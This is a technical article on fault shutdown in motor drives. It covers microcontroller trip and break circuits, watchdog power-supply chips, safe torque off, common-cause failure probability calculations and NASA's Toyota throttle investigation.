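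The LED stays off after the alarm is cleared. A separate flag records the emergency stop, and the pin stays in its safe state until software clears that flag too. Infineon warns that a second emergency before then has no effect. This is harmless for the pins already stopped, but a program that uses the emergency stop to report faults to an outside circuit could fail to report the second one.

Alarms reach the port emergency stop through SMU_core, so if SMU_core's clock fails, an alarm may never reach the output pins. The standby unit can still signal through the error pins, but a motor drive that must stop after a clock failure needs an external circuit that responds to those error pins.

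### How quickly a short circuit becomes destructive

A short circuit in the motor cable gives a drive very little time. The wiring's inductance, L, limits how fast the current can rise, and with a supply voltage V the rate is:

**rate of current rise = V ÷ L**

In a 400-volt drive with 2 microhenries of inductance in the path of the short circuit, the current rises at 400 ÷ 0.000002 = 200 million amperes per second, or 200 amperes per microsecond. If the motor was drawing 50 amperes and the comparator trips at 100, the current crosses the limit 0.25 microseconds after the short circuit begins.

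The signal then takes time to pass through the chip. For one group of C2000 chips, Texas Instruments (2021) lists a typical delay of 21 nanoseconds and a maximum of 60 nanoseconds between a sudden change at the comparator's input and the resulting change at an output pin. A current rising at 200 amperes per microsecond increases by another 12 amperes in 60 nanoseconds.

The remaining figures are assumptions, since they depend on the transistor and the program. The driver circuit and the transistor take 0.5 microseconds to switch off. The transistor survives a short circuit for 5 microseconds, which takes the place of the fault-tolerant time interval. An interrupt handler needs 1 microsecond to turn off the outputs if the processor is free, but may first have to wait 10 microseconds for a control routine that has masked interrupts.

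| Path from comparator to outputs | Delay after the limit is crossed | Time from short circuit to switch-off | Within 5 µs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to the output stage | 0.06 µs | 0.81 µs | Yes |
| Interrupt, processor free | 1 µs | 1.75 µs | Yes |
| Interrupt, processor busy | 11 µs | 11.75 µs | No |

When the timing is favorable, the interrupt is fast enough, though the current reaches about 400 amperes before the transistor is off, compared with roughly 210 for the direct path. The software protection could easily pass a laboratory test and later fail to save the transistor because the short circuit began at the wrong point in the control routine. The direct path takes the same time whatever the program is doing.

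In the slow case, the formula gives a current of 2,400 amperes. A real transistor limits the current before it reaches that level, but much of the supply voltage then drops across the transistor, which heats up extremely quickly.

A longer cable slows the rise in current. With 20 microhenries of inductance, the current would rise by only 20 amperes per microsecond, and the comparator would trip after 2.5 microseconds. Even a slow response might then come while the transistor could still tolerate the current. But a designer has to allow for the shortest possible path, such as a short circuit at the drive's own terminals.

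### What a filter costs

A comparator this fast also responds to noise. A power transistor produces brief voltage spikes every time it switches, and some can look like an overcurrent. A drive that trips on each spike is useless, and its owner may be tempted to raise the limit or disable the protection. STMicroelectronics therefore provides a digital filter that passes a fault signal to the timer only if the signal persists.

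The filter's length depends on its sampling rate and the number of samples that must agree. In STMicroelectronics' example, a 36 MHz clock is divided by 32 and the filter needs eight samples:

**filter delay = 32 × 8 ÷ 36 MHz = 7.111 microseconds**

STMicroelectronics demonstrates this with a comparator signal that lasts 7.111 microseconds. The timer ignores it, and the PWM signal continues unchanged.

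Adding this delay to the direct path in the worked example brings the total to 7.92 microseconds, well over the 5 microseconds the transistor can withstand. The hardware protection would work as configured but act too late to save the transistor. Changing a few register bits to divide the clock by 2, while keeping eight samples, gives a delay of 0.44 microseconds and a total of 1.25, well within the limit.

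Another drawback of the filter is that it counts samples with a clock, so if the clock stops, the count never finishes. STMicroelectronics guarantees clockless operation only when the programmable filter is off. With the filter on, the company requires a fail-safe clock arrangement, such as an internal clock source or a circuit that detects the loss of the main clock. A designer who turns on the filter to stop false trips may not realise that losing the clock can now disable both the processor and the overcurrent protection, which is a common-cause failure.

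The internal system faults avoid this problem because their route into BRK has no filter. If the clock-failure detector is on, its signal can stop the outputs directly, even when the filter on the comparator's route has stopped working. On chips without a digital filter, the designer can suppress noise with a resistor and capacitor on the board, which also add delay but work without a clock.

### What software can still change

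According to STMicroelectronics, the break function of an STM32L4x6 is off after reset. The timer's outputs are also off, so the motor does not move. The program has to enable the break function and the outputs separately, and it can enable the outputs while the break function is still off.

After start-up, software can defeat the protection in several ways. On a C2000 chip, it can tell a PWM module to ignore a fault input, or select "no change" as the action. On an STM32, it can disable the break function with a single bit. It can also turn off each internal system fault individually, except for the clock-failure signal. But the bit that enables BRK also enables all the system faults, so clearing it disables the clock-failure signal too.

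Software can also bypass the timer. Most microcontroller pins can serve several purposes, so a program can disconnect a pin from the timer and drive it high directly. The trip-zone or break function would then act on a signal that no longer reaches the transistor. Port emergency stop avoids this weakness because it acts at the pin, but a program with the right password can disable it for that pin.

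Both companies provide locks against accidental changes. Texas Instruments (2021) describes separate locks on C2000 chips for the trip-zone configuration, the registers that clear a trip, and the circuit that connects the comparators. Every write to the lock register must include the hexadecimal value A5A5. Like the password on the AURIX registers, this guards against runaway code but not against a program written to open the lock, since the manual gives the value.

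Another Texas Instruments document (2023) describes a stronger lock, which only a reset can open, on critical registers in the same group of chips. If the trip-zone's locks work this way, a program that has set them cannot later change "force low" to "no change".

On the STM32L4x6, STMicroelectronics offers three levels of lock, which software can set only once after a reset. They protect the following settings:

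| Level | Settings that software can no longer change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Dead time, the levels that a break forces, whether the break is on, its polarity, and automatic restart |
| 2 | Those of level 1, plus the polarity of the outputs and whether the timer keeps control of inactive outputs |
| 3 | Those of level 2, plus the mode in which each output generates its signal |

STMicroelectronics recommends at least level 1. Level 1 still lets software change the polarity of the outputs, which level 2 prevents. The polarity determines which voltage counts as inactive during a break, so if a faulty program reverses it, a break could drive an output, at least at first, to the voltage that turns the transistor on.

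Besides the timer, the company recommends locking the pins that sense the current, the amplifiers and comparators that connect them to the timer, and the pins that drive the transistors. Locking those last pins prevents a program from disconnecting them from the timer.

The chain of locks does not cover the circuit that often sets the comparator's limit. A comparator trips when the voltage across a small resistor in the motor's current path exceeds a reference voltage, so the current limit is the reference voltage divided by the resistance. STMicroelectronics recommends producing the reference with an on-chip digital-to-analogue converter, because software can then adjust the limit without extra parts. However, a program could also raise the limit from 100 amperes to 500 with every lock still set, and the comparator, timer and pins would then respond far too late even though they were working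 correctly.

A fixed reference avoids this. The comparator can use a constant voltage generated inside the chip, and the designer sets the limit by choosing the resistor. With a 0.3-volt reference, a 3-milliohm resistor gives a limit of 100 amperes. If the program locks the comparator's settings, changing the limit before the next reset requires replacing a part on the board. STMicroelectronics advises against fixed references where a designer needs to fine-tune the limit, since only a few voltages are available.

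The locks can also block legitimate changes. On the STMicroelectronics forum, Locnvselex_vn (2025) reported that a program could not change the break filter after start-up, although the lock appeared to be off and the program could still change the dead time. An employee replied that the program must set all the relevant bits the first time it writes to that register. A filter that is too long may therefore stay that way until the next reset.

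### Who can restart the outputs

After a trip, something has to decide when the motor may run again. On all three chips, this is normally software.

A program can clear a one-shot trip on a C2000 chip by writing to a register, and can turn the outputs of an STM32L4x6 back on by setting the bit that enables them. Infineon's example code must supply a password to choose which pins the emergency stop affects, but it clears the stop with two ordinary writes. In each case, a program that restarts the motor without finding out what went wrong can undo a correct shutdown within microseconds.

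In STMicroelectronics' timers, neither software nor the automatic restart can turn the outputs back on while the break input still signals a fault. This works for faults that keep the signal active, such as an overheated transistor or a pressed emergency-stop button. It gives little protection against a short circuit, because the current falls once the transistors turn off, and the comparator then stops signaling a fault. The hardware no longer prevents a restart, even though the cable is still damaged.

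If automatic restart is enabled, the timer turns its outputs back on at the next update event, usually once per PWM period, provided the fault signal has cleared. Like a cycle-by-cycle trip, this is useful for limiting current, but in a drive that switches 20,000 times a second it could reconnect the transistors to the same short circuit every 50 microseconds. The direct path may save the transistor each time, but a transistor that can withstand a single short circuit for 5 microseconds may not survive thousands in succession.

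Developers can bring this setting into products by copying example code. STMicroelectronics' *STM32 timers break feature unit* (2025), an introductory article by an employee, includes a sample program that turns automatic restart on and the lock off. Both settings are convenient for a desk demonstration. If a developer copies them into a motor drive, the break function will work, but the outputs will restart on their own and a later mistake in the program could disable the function.

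The C2000's separate lock for clearing trips allows a stricter arrangement. If only a reset can open that lock, start-up code can close it before the motor runs. No program can then clear a one-shot trip, so the motor stays off until the whole chip restarts. The lock also blocks the register that software uses to force a trip, so the program would need another way to stop the motor in an emergency. After the reset, the start-up code should test for the short circuit before it enables the outputs.

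## Shutdown by circuits outside the chip

The trip circuits inside a microcontroller are on the same chip as the processor they protect, and share its power supply and often its clock. According to Infineon, a failing microcontroller either detects the failure and goes into reset, or cannot signal it and behaves unpredictably. In the second case, only a separate circuit can stop the machine.

Infineon requires three circuits outside an AURIX TC3xx: a supply voltage monitor, an error pin monitor, and a watchdog with its own clock. While the chip tests its digital circuits at start-up, they can do nothing else, so an outside device has to detect a test that never finishes.

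### Which failures the error pin reveals

The error pin and its wire can fail too, and the choice among the three signalling modes determines whether anyone finds out.

AURIX uses the steady level by default. If the wire breaks, the receiving input could settle at either level. NXP (2026), which explains how to combine its power-supply chips with AURIX, adds a 10-kilohm resistor that pulls the line low, so a broken wire or a pin that the chip has stopped driving counts as a fault. The resistor does not help if the line is shorted to the supply voltage and stays high.

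In the two-pin mode, the lines carry opposite values and keep swapping them while the chip is working normally. If one line sticks, both soon show the same value, which reveals the problem. A short circuit between the two lines has the same effect. This mode needs a second pin and a second wire.

Receivers differ in what they can detect from a timed signal on a single line. Infineon's TLF35584, a power-supply chip made for use with AURIX, accepts a signal between 10 and 45 kHz. Infineon's *OPTIREG PMIC TLF35584QVHSx* (2022) gives a detection time of 50 to 100 microseconds if the signal stops, whether the line is left high or low. The chip also detects a signal above about 96 kHz, which could mean that the processor's clock is running too fast.

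NXP's FS65 and FS45 chips handle the same kind of signal differently. Their input ignores a low level shorter than about 4 microseconds and treats a longer one as a fault, so the line must alternate at 125 kHz or more, a rate that Infineon's chip would reject. The chips stop the machine if the line is stuck low, but not if it is stuck high. In a laboratory test by NXP, the chip did not react when the line was shorted to the supply voltage or when the signal sped up to 1 MHz.

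To detect a stuck line, NXP has the processor toggle the pin at start-up and check that the other chip registers the change. A short circuit that develops later can stay hidden until the next start.

| Failure | Steady level | Two opposite lines | Timed line, TLF35584 | Timed line, FS65/FS45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line sticks low | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| A line sticks high | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed |
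| A wire breaks and a resistor pulls it low | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The clock stops and the pins freeze | Missed if high | Detected if the receiver times the swaps | Detected | Missed if high |

### A power supply that monitors the processor

The TLF35584 converts a car's battery voltage into the 5 or 3.3 volts that the processor needs. Combining supply and monitoring in one chip is convenient because a chip that powers the processor can also reset it or turn it off.

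The Infineon device has two outputs for shutting down the machine, which Infineon calls safe state signals. A high voltage lets the machine run, and a low voltage stops it. One output reacts immediately. The designer can set the other to react at the same time or 10, 50, 100 or 250 milliseconds later.

Both outputs are low when the power comes on. The chip turns on the processor's supply, releases the processor from reset and gives it about 600 milliseconds to service the watchdog. If the processor misses this deadline, the chip resets it. After a second miss, the chip also switches the processor's supply off and on again. After a third, it enters a fail-safe state, in which it turns off all its regulators for at least about 20 milliseconds. The outputs go high only when the processor has serviced the watchdog and sent a command to enter normal operation, so a processor that never starts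 properly cannot start the motor.

In normal operation, the chip monitors the processor's supply voltages, its own temperature and the error pin. It also has two watchdogs. The window watchdog requires a signal from the processor within a set period, neither too early nor too late, so it detects a program that runs too fast as well as one that has hung.

The functional watchdog checks whether the processor can still calculate. It sends one of 16 four-bit questions, and the processor must reply with four bytes before the period ends. Programmers can have different parts of the program contribute to the reply, so that skipping one part produces a wrong answer. Infineon considers an external question-and-answer watchdog optional because the internal watchdogs can do this check, but it still requires an external watchdog of some kind.

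NXP combines both ideas in one watchdog. The power-supply chip generates a pseudo-random number, and both chips apply the same formula to it. The processor must send the correct answer in the second half of a period that designers can set between 1 and 1,024 milliseconds. With a period of 1 millisecond, NXP recommends answering between 0.55 and 0.9 milliseconds after the period starts, which allows for a 10 per cent error in the power-supply chip's clock. If the processor's clock runs too fast, its answers begin to arrive too early, so the watchdog covers the case of a fast error signal, which NXP's input cannot detect.

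As with the internal watchdogs, a program that answers correctly and on time can still drive the motor wrongly.

### What happens after a missed answer

After one missed answer, the TLF35584 leaves the machine running but sends the processor an interrupt and adds two to a failure counter. Each correct answer lowers the counter by one, to a minimum of zero. When the counter passes a threshold set by software, the chip resets the processor and pulls the immediate output low within 30 microseconds. The other output goes low after its delay.

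Suppose a designer sets the answer period to 10 milliseconds and the threshold to 9. If the processor hangs, the counter rises by 2 each period and reaches 10 after five periods, so the chip reacts after 50 milliseconds. The tolerance of the watchdog's clock can stretch this to about 53 milliseconds.

The counter also tolerates some persistent faults. It rises by two for each wrong answer and falls by one for each correct answer, so it eventually crosses the threshold if the processor gets every second answer wrong. If only every third answer is wrong, the counter goes 2, 1, 0 and starts again, and the outputs stay high indefinitely. A lower threshold would catch this fault, but it would also stop the machine after a single late answer.

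The error pin is much faster. Detection takes at most 100 microseconds and the output another 30, for a total of 130 microseconds. Designers can add a delay of up to about 10 milliseconds to give the processor time to recover. If the error signal resumes alternating in that time, the outputs stay high.

The short circuit in the earlier example destroyed a transistor in 5 microseconds, so even 130 microseconds is far too slow. A drive therefore needs both the trip circuit in the timer, to handle electrical faults that develop within microseconds, and the outside chip, to handle a processor that has stopped working.

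After the reset, the processor has to start up, service the watchdog and request normal operation again before the outputs go high. A permanently broken processor cannot do this, but if the processor recovers, software again controls whether the machine restarts.

### How far the outside chip depends on the processor

The TLF35584's shutdown operates independently of the processor at run time, but the processor configures it. Infineon requires a serial link between the two chips to configure the supply, and the processor can use the same link to answer both watchdogs.

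Over this link, a program can set the thresholds and delays, and it can switch off either watchdog or the error-pin monitoring. The registers for switching them off are protected, but Infineon intends programs to unlock them, for example to disable the watchdogs during a self-test. A monitor on another chip lacks configuration independence if the processor can still write to its registers.

NXP's chips are stricter and let a program disable the watchdog only in an initialisation state, which ends when the program first answers the watchdog correctly. The program can request a return to that state, but the fail-safe output is low there, so the machine stops. A later mistake in the program therefore cannot turn off the watchdog while the motor is running, although the start-up code can still leave it off.

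NXP also separates the monitoring circuits from the rest of the power-supply chip. They have their own regulators, voltage reference and oscillator, and an insulating trench in the silicon surrounds them. If one of the processor's regulators fails, the circuit monitoring that regulator should therefore still work.

The TLF35584 and the processor depend on each other for their tests. The TLF35584 can simulate a wrong voltage at its own comparators, but the processor has to start the test and confirm that the outputs went low. The test shows that a comparator works but does not verify that its threshold is correct. During a test of the whole path, the comparators cannot detect a real voltage or bias-current fault. The digital circuits have no self-test, so the processor has to test the watchdogs by deliberately withholding answers or sending wrong ones.

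The TLF35584 has a pin that keeps it from resetting the processor while an engineer loads a new program. On one of Infineon's demonstration boards, a resistor holds this pin active, and Infineon warns that the chip then doesn't react to any fault. According to the datasheet, though, the chip only stops resetting the processor for watchdog and error-pin faults, and still controls its two outputs. Either way, a developer who copies the board's circuit into a product has to leave out the resistor.

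### From the fail-safe output to the motor

The TLF35584's outputs can supply only a few milliamperes, so they control the machine through other parts. Infineon's *OPTIREG™ FuSa-PMIC TLF35584* (2019) gives the examples of opening a power switch, disabling a transceiver so that a faulty processor cannot send messages, and disconnecting a motor's phases.

The quickest way to stop a motor is to disable the gate drivers, the chips that turn the microcontroller's weak signals into the voltages that switch the power transistors. Many gate drivers have an enable pin. When its voltage goes low, the driver turns its transistors off in about a microsecond, regardless of the PWM signal it receives. This works even if a program bypasses the timer's trip circuit by driving the microcontroller's pins directly.

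Disabling the driver cannot turn off a transistor that has failed and conducts permanently, but a relay or another switch in the supply line can still disconnect the motor. A relay's coil holds its contacts closed against a spring, which opens them when the coil loses current. Opening typically takes several milliseconds, and a large current can weld the contacts together. Designers who need more certainty put two relays in series and choose relays with mechanically linked contacts, so that an auxiliary contact reveals a weld before the next start.

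Cutting the supply is not always enough either. In electric power steering, the driver can still turn the motor through the steering column. If two failed transistors connect the windings to each other, the turning motor acts as a brake and makes the steering heavy. Switches in the motor's phase wires prevent this by separating the windings.

### Safe torque off and its test pulses

Industrial motor drives usually provide this shutdown as a built-in function called safe torque off. IEC 61800-5-2, the safety standard for adjustable-speed drives, defines it as a state in which the drive supplies no energy that could produce torque. The motor coasts to a stop unless something else brakes it.

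A common motor drive design has two inputs that need 24 volts each. One supplies the circuit that turns on the high-side transistors, and the other supplies the circuit that turns on the low-side transistors. If either voltage disappears, the drive can no longer send current from the positive terminal through the motor to the negative one. The drive's processor is not involved, so a hung program cannot keep the motor turning.

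The function works even if one power transistor fails and conducts permanently. A three-phase motor turns only if the drive switches several transistors in the right order, and one stuck transistor cannot do that. If two fail in different half-bridges, a permanent-magnet motor may jerk once and then hold still. The largest possible movement is:

**maximum jerk = 180° ÷ number of pole pairs**

A motor with four pole pairs could turn up to 45 degrees, which may be enough to crush a hand in a press. Safe torque off also leaves the drive connected to the mains, so an electrician has to open an isolating switch before touching the motor's terminals.

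Two channels protect against a single failure only if someone finds the first failure before the second occurs. If one of the 24-volt wires touches another live wire, that input stays on permanently. The machine still stops through the other channel, so nobody notices the problem.

The safety controller that supplies the drive with two voltages on separate wires checks the wiring with test pulses. It switches one channel off for a fraction of a millisecond and checks that the voltage falls on that wire only. If the voltage stays up, the wire is connected to another supply. If it falls on both wires, they are touching. The drive filters out such short interruptions, so the motor keeps running. The filter delay has to be longer than the pulse, and it adds to the reaction time of a real stop.

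Test pulses check the controller's outputs and the wiring, but not whether the drive would remove the torque. To test that, operators have to trigger the function, which they normally do when the machine is idle.

IEC 61800-5-2 defines the safe torque off function and how reliable it must be, but does not specify the circuit. Some drives receive the command over a network and process it in certified software, so a data sheet that lists "safe torque off" does not guarantee that the function works without software at run time.

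### When cutting the power is the wrong stop

IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. The drive functions in the last column come from IEC 61800-5-2.

| Stop category | What happens | Drive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The actuators lose power at once | Safe torque off |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the actuators lose power | Safe stop 1 |
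| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | Safe stop 2 |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. Category 2 suits ordinary stops, such as when a robot arm must hold its position while a worker loads the next part.

Cutting the power at once is simple, but it also removes the motor's ability to brake. For a steady deceleration, the stopping distance is:

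**stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)**

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motor immediately. If a heavy trolley is moving at 2 metres per second and friction slows it by 0.2 metres per second every second, it rolls another 10 metres after the power is cut. If the motor stays powered and brakes the trolley ten times as hard, it stops in one second, within 1 metre. Keeping the power on for that second is therefore safer for a person standing 3 metres away in the trolley's path.

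A hoist that loses torque drops its load unless a mechanical brake holds it. The brake takes time to close, so the drive should hold the load until the brake has engaged.

Braking under power relies on the drive, which may be the part that failed. A drive with a broken processor cannot slow the motor in a controlled way. One solution is a timer, separate from the drive's main program, that removes the torque after a fixed period whether or not the motor has stopped. When the software works, it makes the stop gentler, but removing the torque does not depend on it.

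The TLF35584's two outputs allow a similar sequence. The immediate output can signal the drive to brake, and the delayed output can open the power switch up to 250 milliseconds later. But the delayed output draws its power from the processor's supply. Infineon notes that if a fault is serious enough for the TLF35584 to turn that supply off, both outputs go low together. The system must therefore be able to tolerate an immediate power cut.

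### Making a lost signal stop the machine

All these circuits allow operation only while a signal is present, so losing the signal causes a stop. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip". The error line falls low when nothing drives it, and resistors inside the TLF35584 pull its two outputs low in the same way. Relays open by spring force, and safe torque off acts when its 24-volt input is lost. An emergency-stop button normally has closed contacts that open when it is pressed, so a cut cable has the same effect as pressing the button. Trains have used this principle since the nineteenth century in brakes that are held off by air pressure, so a burst hose stops the train.

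A de-energise-to-trip circuit keeps a voltage on the shutdown wire during normal operation and stops the machine when that voltage is lost, so a break in the wire stops the machine at once. If the wire carried a voltage only in an emergency, a break would be a latent fault, unnoticed until the shutdown was needed. The drawback of de-energise to trip is that minor faults such as loose connectors can cause unnecessary stops.

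Designers can break the rule by accident. When an AURIX chip resets, its pins become inputs, and Infineon explains that internal resistors pull them high unless the designer disables those resistors with a configuration pin. If a high voltage turns on the gate driver, the reset could turn on the transistor it was supposed to turn off. The designer can prevent this by disabling the internal resistors and adding resistors on the board that pull the lines low.

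The rule also works only for machines that are safe without power. A ventilator has to keep a patient breathing, and a fast permanent-magnet motor may need three transistors switched on to protect its supply capacitor. Infineon advises designers of such systems to hold the actuators at their last level through a short reset, and to provide a redundant path if the application cannot tolerate the interruption. Both measures need a power source that survives the fault.

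A de-energise-to-trip circuit shuts the system down when the run signal is lost, but it does not protect against a false signal. A signal wire shorted to the supply allows the system to run just as a healthy controller would. To detect this fault, the error line alternates and safety controllers send test pulses. These tests find accidental short circuits as long as the circuit that performs them is still in place.

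These circuits offer little protection against someone who wants the machine to keep running. Manufacturers often ship drives with wire bridges that hold the safe-torque-off inputs at 24 volts, so that customers who do not need the function can use the drive without it. Anyone with access to the cabinet can disconnect the safety controller and refit the bridges. The drive then receives the voltages it needs to run, without any change to software.

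## When the protection fails together with what it protects

Designers guard against accidental failures by duplicating the protection. They put two relays in series, give the safe torque off function two 24-volt inputs, and use a power-supply chip to monitor the processor. A duplicate helps only if the event that disables one copy leaves the other working.

In a common-cause failure, the two copies can fail at different times, as long as both fail within what Lundteigen, in *Reliability Analysis*, calls a relatively short time. For example, if two shutdown valves corrode at the same rate and both stick between inspections, the second has failed before anyone discovers the first.

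### The probability of failure on demand

Engineers rate protection that is rarely needed by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work in an emergency. A shutdown valve may stay open for years, and if it sticks, only a test or a real emergency will reveal it.

Take one channel, meaning a complete chain from sensor to switch. Suppose it has dangerous failures that its own diagnostics miss at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one in 114 years, and technicians test it once a year, so the interval τ is 8,760 hours. A fault can begin at any point in the year, so on average, as Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, explains, half the interval passes before a test finds it:

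**one channel: λτ ÷ 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 4.4 × 10⁻³**

This channel would fail in about one emergency in 230.

If the machine has a second, identical channel and either one can stop it, the protection is lost only when both fail. At a time t after the last test, the chance that a given channel has failed is about λt, so the chance that both have failed independently is about (λt)². Averaged over the year, this is (λτ)² ÷ 3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Squaring the one-channel average would give a divisor of 4 instead of 3. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using FTA* that this is too optimistic, because both channels' chances of having failed are highest just before the test.

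The result so far assumes that the channels fail independently. The usual correction is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assigns a share β of each channel's failures to causes that disable every channel at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the formula for two channels, which with a β of 5 per cent works out as:

**two channels: [(1 − β)λτ]² ÷ 3 + βλτ ÷ 2 = 0.2 × 10⁻⁴ + 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁴**

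Common causes account for about 90 per cent of the total. The second channel makes the protection 18 times better, compared with 171 times if the channels failed independently. Under IEC 61508, the pair falls in the range for safety integrity level 3 (10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³). A designer who left out common causes would place it one level too high, in the range for level 4 (10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴).

These formulas are simplified. The fuller ones in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) also include repair time and the faults that diagnostics detect, with a separate common-cause share for those faults. These additions are usually small if repairs take hours and tests are a year apart.

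### How large the common-cause share really is

The result depends almost entirely on β, which is hard to measure. IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as separation, training and environmental control. The answers give a β of 0.5 to 5 per cent for the logic, and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticisms that many of the questions are ambiguous even to the designers, that the standard does not explain the scores, and that improving a design on one or two points leaves β unchanged.

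Field data suggest that 5 per cent can be too low for the share of common-cause failures. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the people who ran the equipment. They proposed shares between 11 and 20 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in the industry's 2013 handbook. The share was highest for fire dampers, where 23 of 44 undetected dangerous failures belonged to common-cause events.

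With the same failure rate and yearly tests, two channels give:

| Common-cause share β | Probability of failure on demand | Part due to common causes | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | None | 171 times |
| 1% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 64% | 64 times |
| 5% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 18 times |
| 15% | 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 97% | 6 times |

The 15 per cent figure comes from valves and gas detectors, not microcontrollers. The six installations also differed widely, and some had no common-cause events for certain equipment. The figure therefore does not carry over to a motor drive, but it is a good reason to distrust a calculation that works only with a small β.

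### Why a third identical channel adds little

A third identical channel makes independent failures almost irrelevant, since all three would have to fail in the same year, but it does not reduce failures from shared causes. In the beta-factor model, the total probability of failure falls only from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴.

The model is pessimistic here because it assumes that a common cause always disables every channel. The PDS method, a Norwegian refinement, allows for causes that disable only two of the three channels. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, lists a factor of 0.5 for three channels of which any one can act, which lowers the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Using only two channels but lowering β from 5 to 1 per cent gives an even lower total, 6.9 × 10⁻⁵.

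To lower β, engineers distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the property that exposes several devices to that cause. In Lundteigen's example, two pressure sensors both read wrongly because technicians calibrated them with the same faulty procedure. The error in the procedure is the root cause, and its use on both sensors is the coupling factor. Engineers can correct the procedure, which removes that one root cause, or use two different kinds of sensor, which removes the coupling and may also protect against causes nobody has thought of.

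Lundteigen illustrates the case for diversity by comparing two ways to back up an electronic system that protects a vessel from overpressure. One is a second electronic system, which would probably have similar sensors and valves, a controller from the same vendor and the same maintenance staff. The other is a mechanical relief valve, which the pressure itself forces open, so it shares no sensor or controller with the first system.

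A shared power supply is another coupling factor. De-energise to trip protects against loss of power, but not against an overvoltage that damages both channels. If such faults disable both channels undetected at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a tenth of the rate for one channel, then with yearly tests they add 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, nearly twice that of the pair itself. A third channel on the same supply would leave this figure unchanged, whereas a separate supply or an overvoltage cut-off would reduce it.

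A microcontroller sits on a grid of solder balls, and a ball can short-circuit to its neighbours. If a designer wires two redundant sensors to neighbouring balls, one short circuit may disable both channels. Infineon therefore divides the balls on two AURIX packages into eight groups and tells designers to take a signal and its backup from groups that do not adjoin.

Using two kinds of equipment requires two sets of spare parts and procedures. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid such diversity because maintenance staff may make more mistakes. Diversity also does not help if both channels follow the same wrong specification.

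### Testing a path that is almost never used

Faults in the shutdown path are usually latent, so regular testing helps. In the formula for one channel, the failure probability is proportional to the interval between tests. A single channel tested monthly has a failure probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, not far from the 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ of two channels tested yearly.

The best test is to trigger a false alarm. While the motor is stopped, the drive's software can do this by shifting the overcurrent limit, as AURIX start-up code does with its voltage limits. The software then checks that the alarm set its flag, that the timer's outputs became inactive and that the gate driver turned the transistors off. The last check requires a return wire to the chip. Infineon describes an arrangement in which the signal at the actuator runs back to a timer input, and software compares it with the signal the chip sent.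 Finally, the software restores the limit and clears the trip.

Many designers test the path in pieces, because a complete test would stop the machine. The pieces have to overlap, because if one test ends at the fault collection unit's input and the next begins at its output, both can miss a fault inside the unit. A test can also cause the fault it is meant to detect, for instance if the test program changes a limit and doesn't restore it. A technician who tests both channels on the same afternoon can disable both by repeating a mistake, so it is safer to test them on different days.

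Some faults go undetected in every test. The PDS method counts these separately, and Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a fire detector in the wrong place, which may pass each test but never detect a fire. Similarly, a test that injects an alarm does not show that the sensor would detect a real overcurrent.

Suppose the yearly test of the single channel finds 90 per cent of dangerous faults, and the rest remain until someone replaces the equipment after ten years. The faults that the test finds contribute 3.9 × 10⁻³ to the risk, and the tenth that it misses contributes 4.4 × 10⁻³, more than half of the total.

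### The dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle

Starting with the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the mechanical linkage between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its throttle with sensors, a motor and software. Toyota drivers reported sudden acceleration, and in 2010 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA whether the electronics could be the cause.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, published in February 2011, describes five fail-safe modes in Toyota's electronic throttle system, from limited pedal control to engine shutdown. The system had two pedal sensors, a main processor and a monitor. If one pedal sensor failed, a "limp home" mode limited the throttle to about 15 degrees above idle. If either sensor showed a released pedal, the system cut the fuel above 2,500 revolutions per minute,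 regardless of throttle position.

NASA's engineers had access to the designs and to more than 280,000 lines of source code. They concentrated on the 2005 Camry. They also took six cars whose owners had complained and exposed them to strong electromagnetic interference, which slowed or stalled some engines but never opened a throttle.

NASA identified two hypothetical ways for the electronics to cause a large acceleration without leaving a trouble code. The first was two electrical faults in the pedal sensors that together imitated a pressed pedal. The second was a software malfunction in the main processor that opened the throttle and kept fuel and ignition working normally, without the monitor detecting it. NASA searched the code for such a malfunction and found none. It concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that the lack of proof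 "does not mean it could not occur".

The investigation did find a latent fault in one pedal, where a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that can grow from tin plating, had shorted the two sensor signals together. NASA reproduced this short circuit in a 2005 Camry. If the short was present before the driver started the car with the pedal partly pressed, no trouble code appeared. Pressing the pedal slowly could then open the throttle fully, and braking did not close it. A quick press triggered limp-home mode. Releasing the pedal always closed the throttle, so the whisker alone did not cause a runaway, but it left the car vulnerable to a further fault. NHTSA looked for such a fault in data from 188 vehicles that had drawn complaints and found no proof of one.

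The brakes were the diverse backup, and NASA found no electrical path by which the throttle system could disable them. But the two were physically connected, because the power brakes used vacuum from the engine. With the throttle open 35 degrees or more, a driver who pumped the brake pedal used up some or all of the stored vacuum, so an open throttle could weaken the main defence against it. NHTSA showed that a six-cylinder Camry at up to 30 miles per hour could still slow at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity if the driver pressed the brake pedal with a force of 112 pounds.

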